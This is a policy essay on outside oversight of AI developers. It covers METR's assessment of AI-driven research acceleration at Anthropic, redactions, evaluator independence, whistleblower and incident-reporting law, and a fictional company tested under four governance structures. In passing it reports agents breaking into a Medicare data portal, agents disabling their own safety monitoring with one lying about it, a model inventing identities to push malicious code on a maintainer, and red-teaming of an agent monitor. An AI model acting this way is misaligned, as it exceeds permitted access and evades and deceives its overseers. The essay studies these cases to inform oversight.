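METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people. The material METR received included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in each part of training, and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

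Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified, easily graded tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

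METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, hiring and other causes would have raised the pace by only about a fifth on their own. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. In informal polls, they estimated that AI made them 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Even when AI helps engineers write experiments faster, they may still wait weeks for computers to run them.

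Readers cannot properly check the conclusion because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the information was commercially sensitive.

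That reason is plausible, since competitors would want a description of what sped up Anthropic's research. It could also justify hiding almost any fact about how powerful a model is, and nobody outside the company could overrule its decision. As safeguards, METR could reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and tell readers whether a finding depended on the missing text. An evaluator who has seen the original can also judge the stated reasons, as METR (2026) did in March when it reviewed the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models.

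In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the published part that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Four days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

Anthropic also dropped one planned check before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. If Stein is right that companies under pressure cut whatever outsiders can't see, investors and the public needed this check most. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a developer that wants credit for resisting market pressure should let someone verify that it still funds safety work.

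### What an evaluator can vouch for

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules set by others, but AI safety has no such settled rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too general to prove or disprove cleanly. Cotra wants evaluators to work more like scientists than auditors, investigating open questions and publishing as much of their evidence as they can.

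Evaluators are fairly good at comparing a company's public statements with its private data, as METR did with the figure of 1.97, and at showing that a safeguard fails. In one exercise that METR lists, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR had found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March.

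Attacking a model can prove that it has a weakness but not that it is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw, and that the tests would expose such a flaw 70% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 7%, which is a real improvement but still too high to call the model safe. The tests may also be weaker than they look, because training can raise a model's score on a safety benchmark without improving its behavior elsewhere.

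The evaluator's verdict also depends on who supplied the evidence. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. An honest evaluator can work under these terms, but the result is closer to a review of the company's evidence than to an independent examination.

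On 15 October, Anthropic went further, announcing that it was giving METR employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Dario Amodei had compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks.

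Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors, because supervisors have legal powers, while Anthropic can take away any power METR has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, because some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies' employees and the two groups share a research centre. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work, and recently raised about $71 million from other sources. But one member of the assessment team had received a job offer from Anthropic. That person declined the offer, METR disclosed it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

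Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority. METR acknowledges that it might lose access in future if it criticises redactions, so even a well-funded evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism. But Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February report in May, and Anthropic still let METR's staff in that August. Evaluators with legal power can also be too lenient. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, conducted after the financial crisis, found that the bank's supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they worked in. A law could address both problems by giving evaluators a right of access and assigning individual evaluators to a different company every few years.

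### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees often know about problems that an evaluator would not think to ask about. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who work on safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. The catastrophe must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give staff a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company, according to BillTrack50.

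The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues who can investigate the problem. It does not mention journalists or private evaluators such as METR.

This gap may matter in a dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

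The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from openly disagreeing about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher trying to help an evaluator may share more than the rules allow. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the rules to judge. Meanwhile, OpenAI's other researchers have reason to wonder how much they can safely tell METR, and guarded answers would weaken an investigation that depends on interviews. An access agreement could prevent much of this by listing the subjects on which staff may speak freely to an evaluator and requiring someone outside management to rule on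 any alleged breach before the company dismisses anyone.

The threat of losing shares can also keep people quiet. In 2024 journalists discovered that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after these reports and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

A stock listing gives employees some extra protection. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company may not punish staff who report suspected fraud against its shareholders. An Anthropic researcher who believes that the company has misled investors about safety therefore gained this protection in November. The SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. But securities law gives little help to a researcher who sees a danger that the company has never mentioned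 to investors and that wouldn't affect its value.

### Incidents that come to light months later

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June. In one June case, an agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

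Even a strict reading of California's law would probably not have required a report. SB 53 covers four kinds of critical incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's inner workings, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this injures or kills someone.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

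The Medicare break-in injured nobody, so only the fourth category might apply, and only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI. Two later cases come closer to fitting that category. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied doing so. The company is the first to judge whether this behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

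The law also directs reports to the state where the developer does business, although the victim may be on another continent. European data-protection law offers a better model. Companies must generally notify a regulator within 72 hours of discovering a breach of personal data, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A similar rule for AI agents would require a developer to tell the owner of any system its agent entered without permission, even if no one was hurt.

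Ranking developers by how many incidents they publish would be a mistake, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more cases than one that doesn't look. Bot Mutiny lists one of Anthropic's own incidents, a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. If journalists and politicians punish the companies that report the most incidents, other companies will report fewer of theirs.

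Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator usually won't fine them or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation, though accidents and crimes don't qualify. An AI law could similarly reduce the penalty for an incident that a developer reports promptly and raise it for one that somebody else uncovers.

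### What openness costs

Some secrecy has a sound purpose. Anthropic argues that publishing everything would help malicious users and reveal commercial details about computing power and training. A rival that learned how Anthropic had accelerated its research could copy the method, which would speed up the race between developers. The case for secrecy is strongest for the information METR found most useful, because the best evidence of rapid progress often shows how to achieve it.

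When a company publishes its safety methods, the help this gives rivals is mostly a benefit. Cotra reports that researchers at AI companies read other companies' published reports to learn how to monitor and train their own models, but usually don't find the detail they need. Competitors face legal and social obstacles to sharing methods privately, so good safeguards spread mainly through publication. Keeping a safety method secret for commercial advantage is hard to reconcile with a mission to benefit humanity.

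Sharing secrets with outsiders also creates new targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March, and that in May they searched its systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. Six evaluators with nearly the access of employees are attractive targets, so outsiders who can see a company's secrets should have to follow security rules as strict as the company's own.

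The timing of disclosure also matters. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, notes that Anthropic admitted to an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that catch dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. Disclosing the gap after it was fixed lets other developers check their own classifiers without showing attackers a weakness they could still exploit.

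Companies also learn to write reports that look good. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague statement is hard to prove false, so the rule may encourage vagueness. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was still slightly reassured by Anthropic's August report because it revealed alarming facts that the company had no duty to disclose, though Mowshowitz was assuming that it had not left out the worst ones.

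A short, fixed list of figures would be harder to slant than 186 pages of prose. Each developer could publish the same figures every quarter, such as its estimate of how much AI speeds up its research (with a range), the share of its computing power used for safety work, its average delay in reporting incidents, and the number of evaluators' requests it refused. Companies would still find ways to make some of these figures look better, but a sudden change would at least prompt outsiders to ask why.

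### A different level of detail for each reader

The conflict between openness and secrecy eases if different readers get different amounts of information. Parts of this arrangement already exist:

| Reader | What they should get | What goes wrong now |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Conclusions with ranges, incidents, fixed figures, and a note of where and why the company removed evidence | The company decides alone what to remove |
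| Officials | The unredacted risk report and full details of incidents, exempt from public records requests | Californian officials get mostly summaries, and Australia's heard three months late |
| Evaluators | Internal data, unreleased models and private conversations with staff | The company can refuse requests or end the arrangement |

The weakest outside check in America is the government's access to evidence. METR has seen much more of Anthropic's evidence than any public official is known to have seen, but it cannot order the company to do anything, while officials can. Mowshowitz has backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, partly to obtain METR's full report. A standing duty to give the unredacted report to a small, secure government office would be better, since a subpoena depends on a politician taking an interest. The EU is already closer to this. Under its code, developers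 send full model reports to the EU's AI Office, and the Commission can demand access to a model if it needs to investigate.

If METR thought that Anthropic had redacted a finding without good reason, an official who had read both the full and redacted versions could settle the dispute, and Anthropic could appeal to a court. Most redactions should also expire. Details of a training method may be very valuable in November 2026 but worth little two years later, when competitors have better methods, so the company could publish them then unless it showed that they were still dangerous.

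An outside evaluator who finds a serious danger can publish only what the company allows, so the bodies that guard the company's mission should also get the unredacted report. They could act on it the same week, since Anthropic's trustees can replace a majority of the board and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

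## Testing the designs against five events

How fast trustees, a committee or a group of shareholders could act depends on vote counts and on clauses that seem minor until there is a dispute. This section uses five disputes at a fictional developer, Alder, as examples, and every figure about Alder is invented.

### An invented company with four possible structures

Alder is a listed Delaware public benefit corporation with 10 billion shares trading at $50, so the market values it at $500 billion. Three founders, one of them the chief executive, own 10% of the shares, split equally. The 5,000 staff own 15%, and outside investors own 75%. Alder needs to raise $60 billion every year, which means selling 1.2 billion new shares at $50.

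The board has seven directors, who serve one-year terms. If all seven attend, a decision takes four votes. But under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, four directors are normally a quorum and a majority of those present can decide, so three votes may be enough.

| Structure | Who elects the directors | Votes needed to replace most of them |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit corporation alone | All shareholders, with one vote a share | More than 5 billion of 10 billion |
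| Trust | Five trustees elect four; shareholders elect three | 3 of 5 trustees |
| Nonprofit | A nonprofit's nine directors appoint all seven; five people sit on both boards | 5 of 9 nonprofit directors |
| Founders | All shareholders, but founders' shares carry ten votes each | More than 9.5 billion of 19 billion; the founders have 10 billion |

The trust's removal clause lets holders of 8 billion shares (80%) abolish it. The nonprofit owns 2 billion shares that outside investors hold in the other versions, and its safety committee can halt a release.

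In all four versions, shareholders who together own at least $2 million of stock (40,000 shares) can sue the directors for failing to balance profit with the public purpose. If Alder were unlisted, they would need 200 million shares, worth $10 billion. An attorney general can also sue the nonprofit, and large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees.

| Event | Benefit corporation alone | Trust | Nonprofit | Founders | What outsiders learn |
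|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board delays a model | Holds unless over 5 billion votes remove the board | Holds unless 3 trustees object | Holds unless 5 nonprofit directors object | Holds unless the founders object | Perhaps nothing before the next quarterly accounts |
| Rival bids $70 a share | Succeeds if over 5 billion votes support it | Fails unless 3 trustees support it or holders of 8 billion shares abolish the trust | Fails unless 5 nonprofit directors support it | Fails while the founders stay together | A public offer at once; a private one perhaps never |
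| Shares halve, staff may leave | No vote can keep them | The same, but staff could help investors abolish the trust | The same | The same, and the next funding round cuts the founders' vote to 46.7% | The price at once; most resignations never |
| Investor wants a board seat | 4 directors can add one | An eighth seat ends the trust's majority | 5 nonprofit directors must agree | The founders must agree, and their vote may fall to 49.5% | The sale and the new director within four business days |
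| Chief executive hides an incident | 4 directors can dismiss him once they know | The same; 3 trustees can insist | The same; 5 nonprofit directors can insist | The founders can reverse the dismissal | Nothing until somebody talks |

### A six-month delay

The board wants to hold back a model, which would cost Alder $8 billion in revenue. If Alder never recovers any of that revenue and its other costs stay the same, the loss is 80 cents a share, or 1.6% of the share price. Investors may fear a larger loss, for example if customers leave for good.

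If Alder is only a benefit corporation, its shareholders can remove the directors without giving a reason. If the founders and staff cast their 2.5 billion votes for the board, more than two-thirds of the outside shares would have to vote against it. Alder could not use a bylaw to require a supermajority for removal. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Court Invalidates Supermajority Bylaw to Remove Directors Without Cause* (2017) describes how a judge struck down such a bylaw at Nutrisystem, a diet company.

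But timing may matter more than the number of votes. Under Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, shareholders can act without a meeting by signing written consents, unless the charter forbids it. They have 60 days to collect the signatures, so they could replace the board and still release the model about four months early. If the charter forbids consents and investors have no right to call a special meeting, they must wait for the annual meeting, which could be more than a year away and might come after the delay has ended.

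With a trust, the investors can replace at most three directors, because only the trust can remove without cause the four it elects. The nonprofit loses $1.6 billion on its own shares, but if Alder copies OpenAI's rule, directors must ignore shareholders' losses when making safety decisions. The founders, by contrast, can dismiss all seven directors by signing one document, so the delay lasts only as long as they want it to.

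Outsiders may not notice any of this, since a company doesn't have to announce a delay to a product it never promised. A lawsuit would probably fail if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest.

### A rival offers $70 a share

The bid is worth $700 billion, $200 billion above market value. The Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* requires board approval for a merger, so a hostile bidder has to win over the directors or replace them.

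Buying shares before a merger is awkward for a bidder. Delaware Code's *Business combinations with interested stockholders* (2022) stops a large shareholder from merging with the company for three years unless the board approved beforehand or the bidder reached 85% of the voting stock in the purchase that made it a large shareholder. The rule starts at a 15% holding, and the 85% calculation excludes insiders' shares, according to UpCounsel's *DGCL 203*. If the founders are all directors and executives, their shares are excluded and the bidder needs 85% of the remaining 9 billion, or 7.65 billion. Even if every outside investor sold, the bidder would still need 150 million shares from the staff, a tenth of their holding.

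It would be easier for a bidder to stay below 15% and persuade shareholders to elect directors who will approve the deal. If directors served one-year terms, the bidder could do this at a single annual meeting. Staggered terms would force it to win elections at two annual meetings, which can be thirteen months apart, and *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017) notes that most hostile bidders won't keep an offer open that long.

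The trust can refuse the bid even if every shareholder likes it, but the bidder could then try to use the removal clause. Outside investors have 7.5 billion of the 8 billion votes needed, so the bidder would need only a third of the staff's shares in addition to theirs, and the average employee would gain $6 million from the sale. Alder could close this gap by counting only shares held by the same owner for, say, two years in removal votes, which would exclude the bidder's newly bought shares.

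The nonprofit would gain $40 billion from the sale, which could fund many grants. Five of its directors could accept the offer, though an attorney general might sue to stop them.

Each founder would make $6.7 billion more by selling to the bidder than by selling at the market price. If one of them sold, those shares would lose their extra votes and the other two founders would have 41.7% of the total. The bidder could then win a majority, which was impossible before the sale, but it would need about 86% of the remaining votes, and that would be hard to get.

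If the bidder makes a public offer to shareholders, the board must publish its response within ten business days. The board can usually keep a private approach secret. Shareholders can sue over a refusal, but under the reasoning in the MPower case they would struggle to win if the directors had properly weighed the public purpose.

### The shares halve

The structures differ least in this event. At $25 a share, the average employee's stake falls from $15 million to $7.5 million. Four directors can offer the staff more pay, but neither they nor the people with the power to replace them can make employees stay.

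Making up the whole loss with stock would take 1.5 billion new shares, increasing Alder's share count by 15%. Paying each employee an extra $3 million in cash to stay for a year would cost $15 billion and increase the new money Alder needs that year by a quarter. Cash is probably better if Alder has it, because it doesn't give employees another reason to care about next month's share price.

The trust is in the most danger, because investors and staff have both lost money and together hold 9 billion shares, more than they need to vote to abolish it. In the nonprofit version, the staff have no such vote and can only threaten to leave, though that threat was enough to make OpenAI's board back down in 2023.

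The founders' trouble comes later. Alder must now sell 2.4 billion shares to raise $60 billion, and if the new shares carry one vote each, the founders' part of the vote falls to

10 / (19 + 2.4) = 46.7%

The fall in Alder's share price also makes the company cheaper to acquire. A bid 40% above the market price would now be $35 a share, well below the price before the fall.

The public sees the share price at once and hears within days if a top executive leaves, but it may never hear about engineers leaving. Investors have no grounds to sue over a fall in the price unless Alder misled them beforehand.

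### Sixty billion dollars for a board seat

An investor offers to buy 1.2 billion new shares at $50 each and wants to appoint a director. After the purchase, it would own 10.7% of the company.

In the benefit corporation, four directors can usually create an eighth seat and fill it themselves. Shareholders could later vote the new director out, unless the investor's contract made that costly.

The same step would seriously weaken the trust. Its four directors would be half of an eight-member board, so they could no longer pass anything without another director's vote. If a deadlock threatened irreparable injury to the business, a court could appoint a custodian. A charter that gives the trust "a majority" of seats instead of "four" avoids the problem. The trust could also ask the court to rule on whether the new director's appointment was valid, as any stockholder can, even with a single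 share.

The nonprofit can appoint the investor's candidate and keep the power to remove them. The founders can promise to vote for the candidate, but the sale itself costs them their majority if the new shares have votes:

10 / (19 + 1.2) = 49.5%

Alder could sell only $50 billion of one-vote shares, or ten months' worth of funding, before the founders lost their majority. To stay in control, they need either non-voting shares for investors or a single share with a fixed percentage of the vote, as in Anthropic's Class F design.

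The investor may value a board seat more for the information it provides than for its one vote in eight. Any director can inspect company records for a purpose related to the job, and the company has to prove that a request is improper. If the investor also builds competing models, Alder should offer it something other than a board seat.

A contract can also make one director much more powerful. According to loops, an earlier version of Anthropic's charter required certain matters, listed in a secret agreement, to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director chosen by preferred shareholders. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, so a trust's four directors could not have approved such a matter alone.

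Alder's best protection is cash. It uses $5 billion of new money a month, so $30 billion in the bank would give it six months to find an investor who asks for less.

### The chief executive hides an incident

A model escapes from a test and damages another company's systems, and Alder's chief executive tells nobody on the board. The vote counts don't matter until someone tells the board what happened.

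Delaware law gives directors little reason to check what executives tell them. Directors who rely in good faith on executives' reports are protected from liability, so those who are deceived will seldom owe damages. The nonprofit is no better placed to detect the deception, because five of its nine directors sit on the board that the chief executive deceived.

Once the directors know, four of them can dismiss the chief executive in the first three versions. If the directors hesitate, the trustees or the nonprofit can replace them within days. Ordinary shareholders need over 5 billion votes to replace them.

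Only in the founders' version may the board lose. The outcome depends mostly on the other two founders, who may be old friends of the chief executive. If they support him, the three of them can dismiss the directors and reinstate him. If they support the board, he has 3.3 billion votes and needs about 6.2 billion of the other shareholders' 9 billion to overturn the board's decision.

Shareholders who sue also have trouble finding evidence. The company records they can demand are mainly board minutes and papers the board received. An incident the chief executive kept from the board won't appear in them. A court can order the company to hand over more only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and meets a high standard of proof. Investors who bought shares relying on false statements could sue for fraud, but they too would first have to learn of the incident.

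Removing a founder from the board through a Delaware court could take years. The court can act only after a felony conviction or a judgment that he was disloyal, and it must also find that he acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm.

### What a disclosure duty changes

Now suppose Alder's charter requires its head of safety to report any serious incident within 24 hours to whoever can replace the board. This changes the outcome of the last event more than the outcomes of the other four.

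Suppose twenty engineers know about the incident, and without the duty each has a 5% chance of telling a director. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If a protected way of reporting raises each engineer's chance to 15%, the chance that a director hears rises to 96%. Real colleagues influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but making people feel modestly safer could still make a director much more likely to hear. The head of safety needs protection too, because a chief executive with the power to dismiss that person could use it to keep them quiet.

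The trust and the nonprofit can receive the report in confidence and act on it. In the benefit corporation, only shareholders can replace the board, and telling them means telling everybody, including attackers who might exploit the same weakness. In the founders' version, the report may reach only people who want to protect the chief executive. A second report to a regulator would help there if the regulator could order Alder to stop using the model.

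Disclosure can also weaken a board that is trying to be careful. If Alder had to announce its six-month delay on the first day, investors in the benefit corporation would have longer to organise against it. Having to disclose a private bid that the board had refused would have the same effect. In the other three versions, investors would learn the same facts but lack the votes to do much about them.

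For the board seat, the effect of disclosure depends on when the notice comes. The trustees can object to the eighth seat if they see the contract three weeks before Alder signs it, but they may have to go to court if they read about it four days afterwards. When the shares halve, a duty to disclose changes almost nothing, because the price is already public and the staff know what they have lost.

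### What to ask for when judging a real company

- The charter. Delaware Code requires it to set out the powers of each class of shares. Check whether a guardian elects a fixed number of directors or a majority, and whether any director has more than one vote. As Popular AI points out about Anthropic, power over board seats and a percentage of the general vote are not parts of one total, so do not add them together.
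- The bylaws, and the charter again, for how quickly someone can replace the board. Look for written consents, special meetings, staggered terms and who fills an empty seat. Unless the documents say otherwise, a trust's remaining directors can fill a vacancy among themselves.
- The trust agreement, the nonprofit's bylaws or the founders' agreement. Find the removal clause, count the votes it needs, and see whether newly bought shares count. For founders, find out what happens when one sells or they disagree.
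- Every agreement that gives an investor a seat, a veto or early access to information. Lenders matter as well, since a Delaware charter can give them votes.
- The largest supply and loan contracts, with their revenue targets and cancellation terms. Then work out how many months the company could last without new money.
- The rules for employees' shares, including the date of the next sale and what people lose if they resign.
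- The incident policy and any contract with an outside evaluator. They should say who tells the guardians, within how many hours, and whether the chief executive can stop or edit the report.
- For each promise in these documents, the name of someone outside management who can go to court to enforce it.
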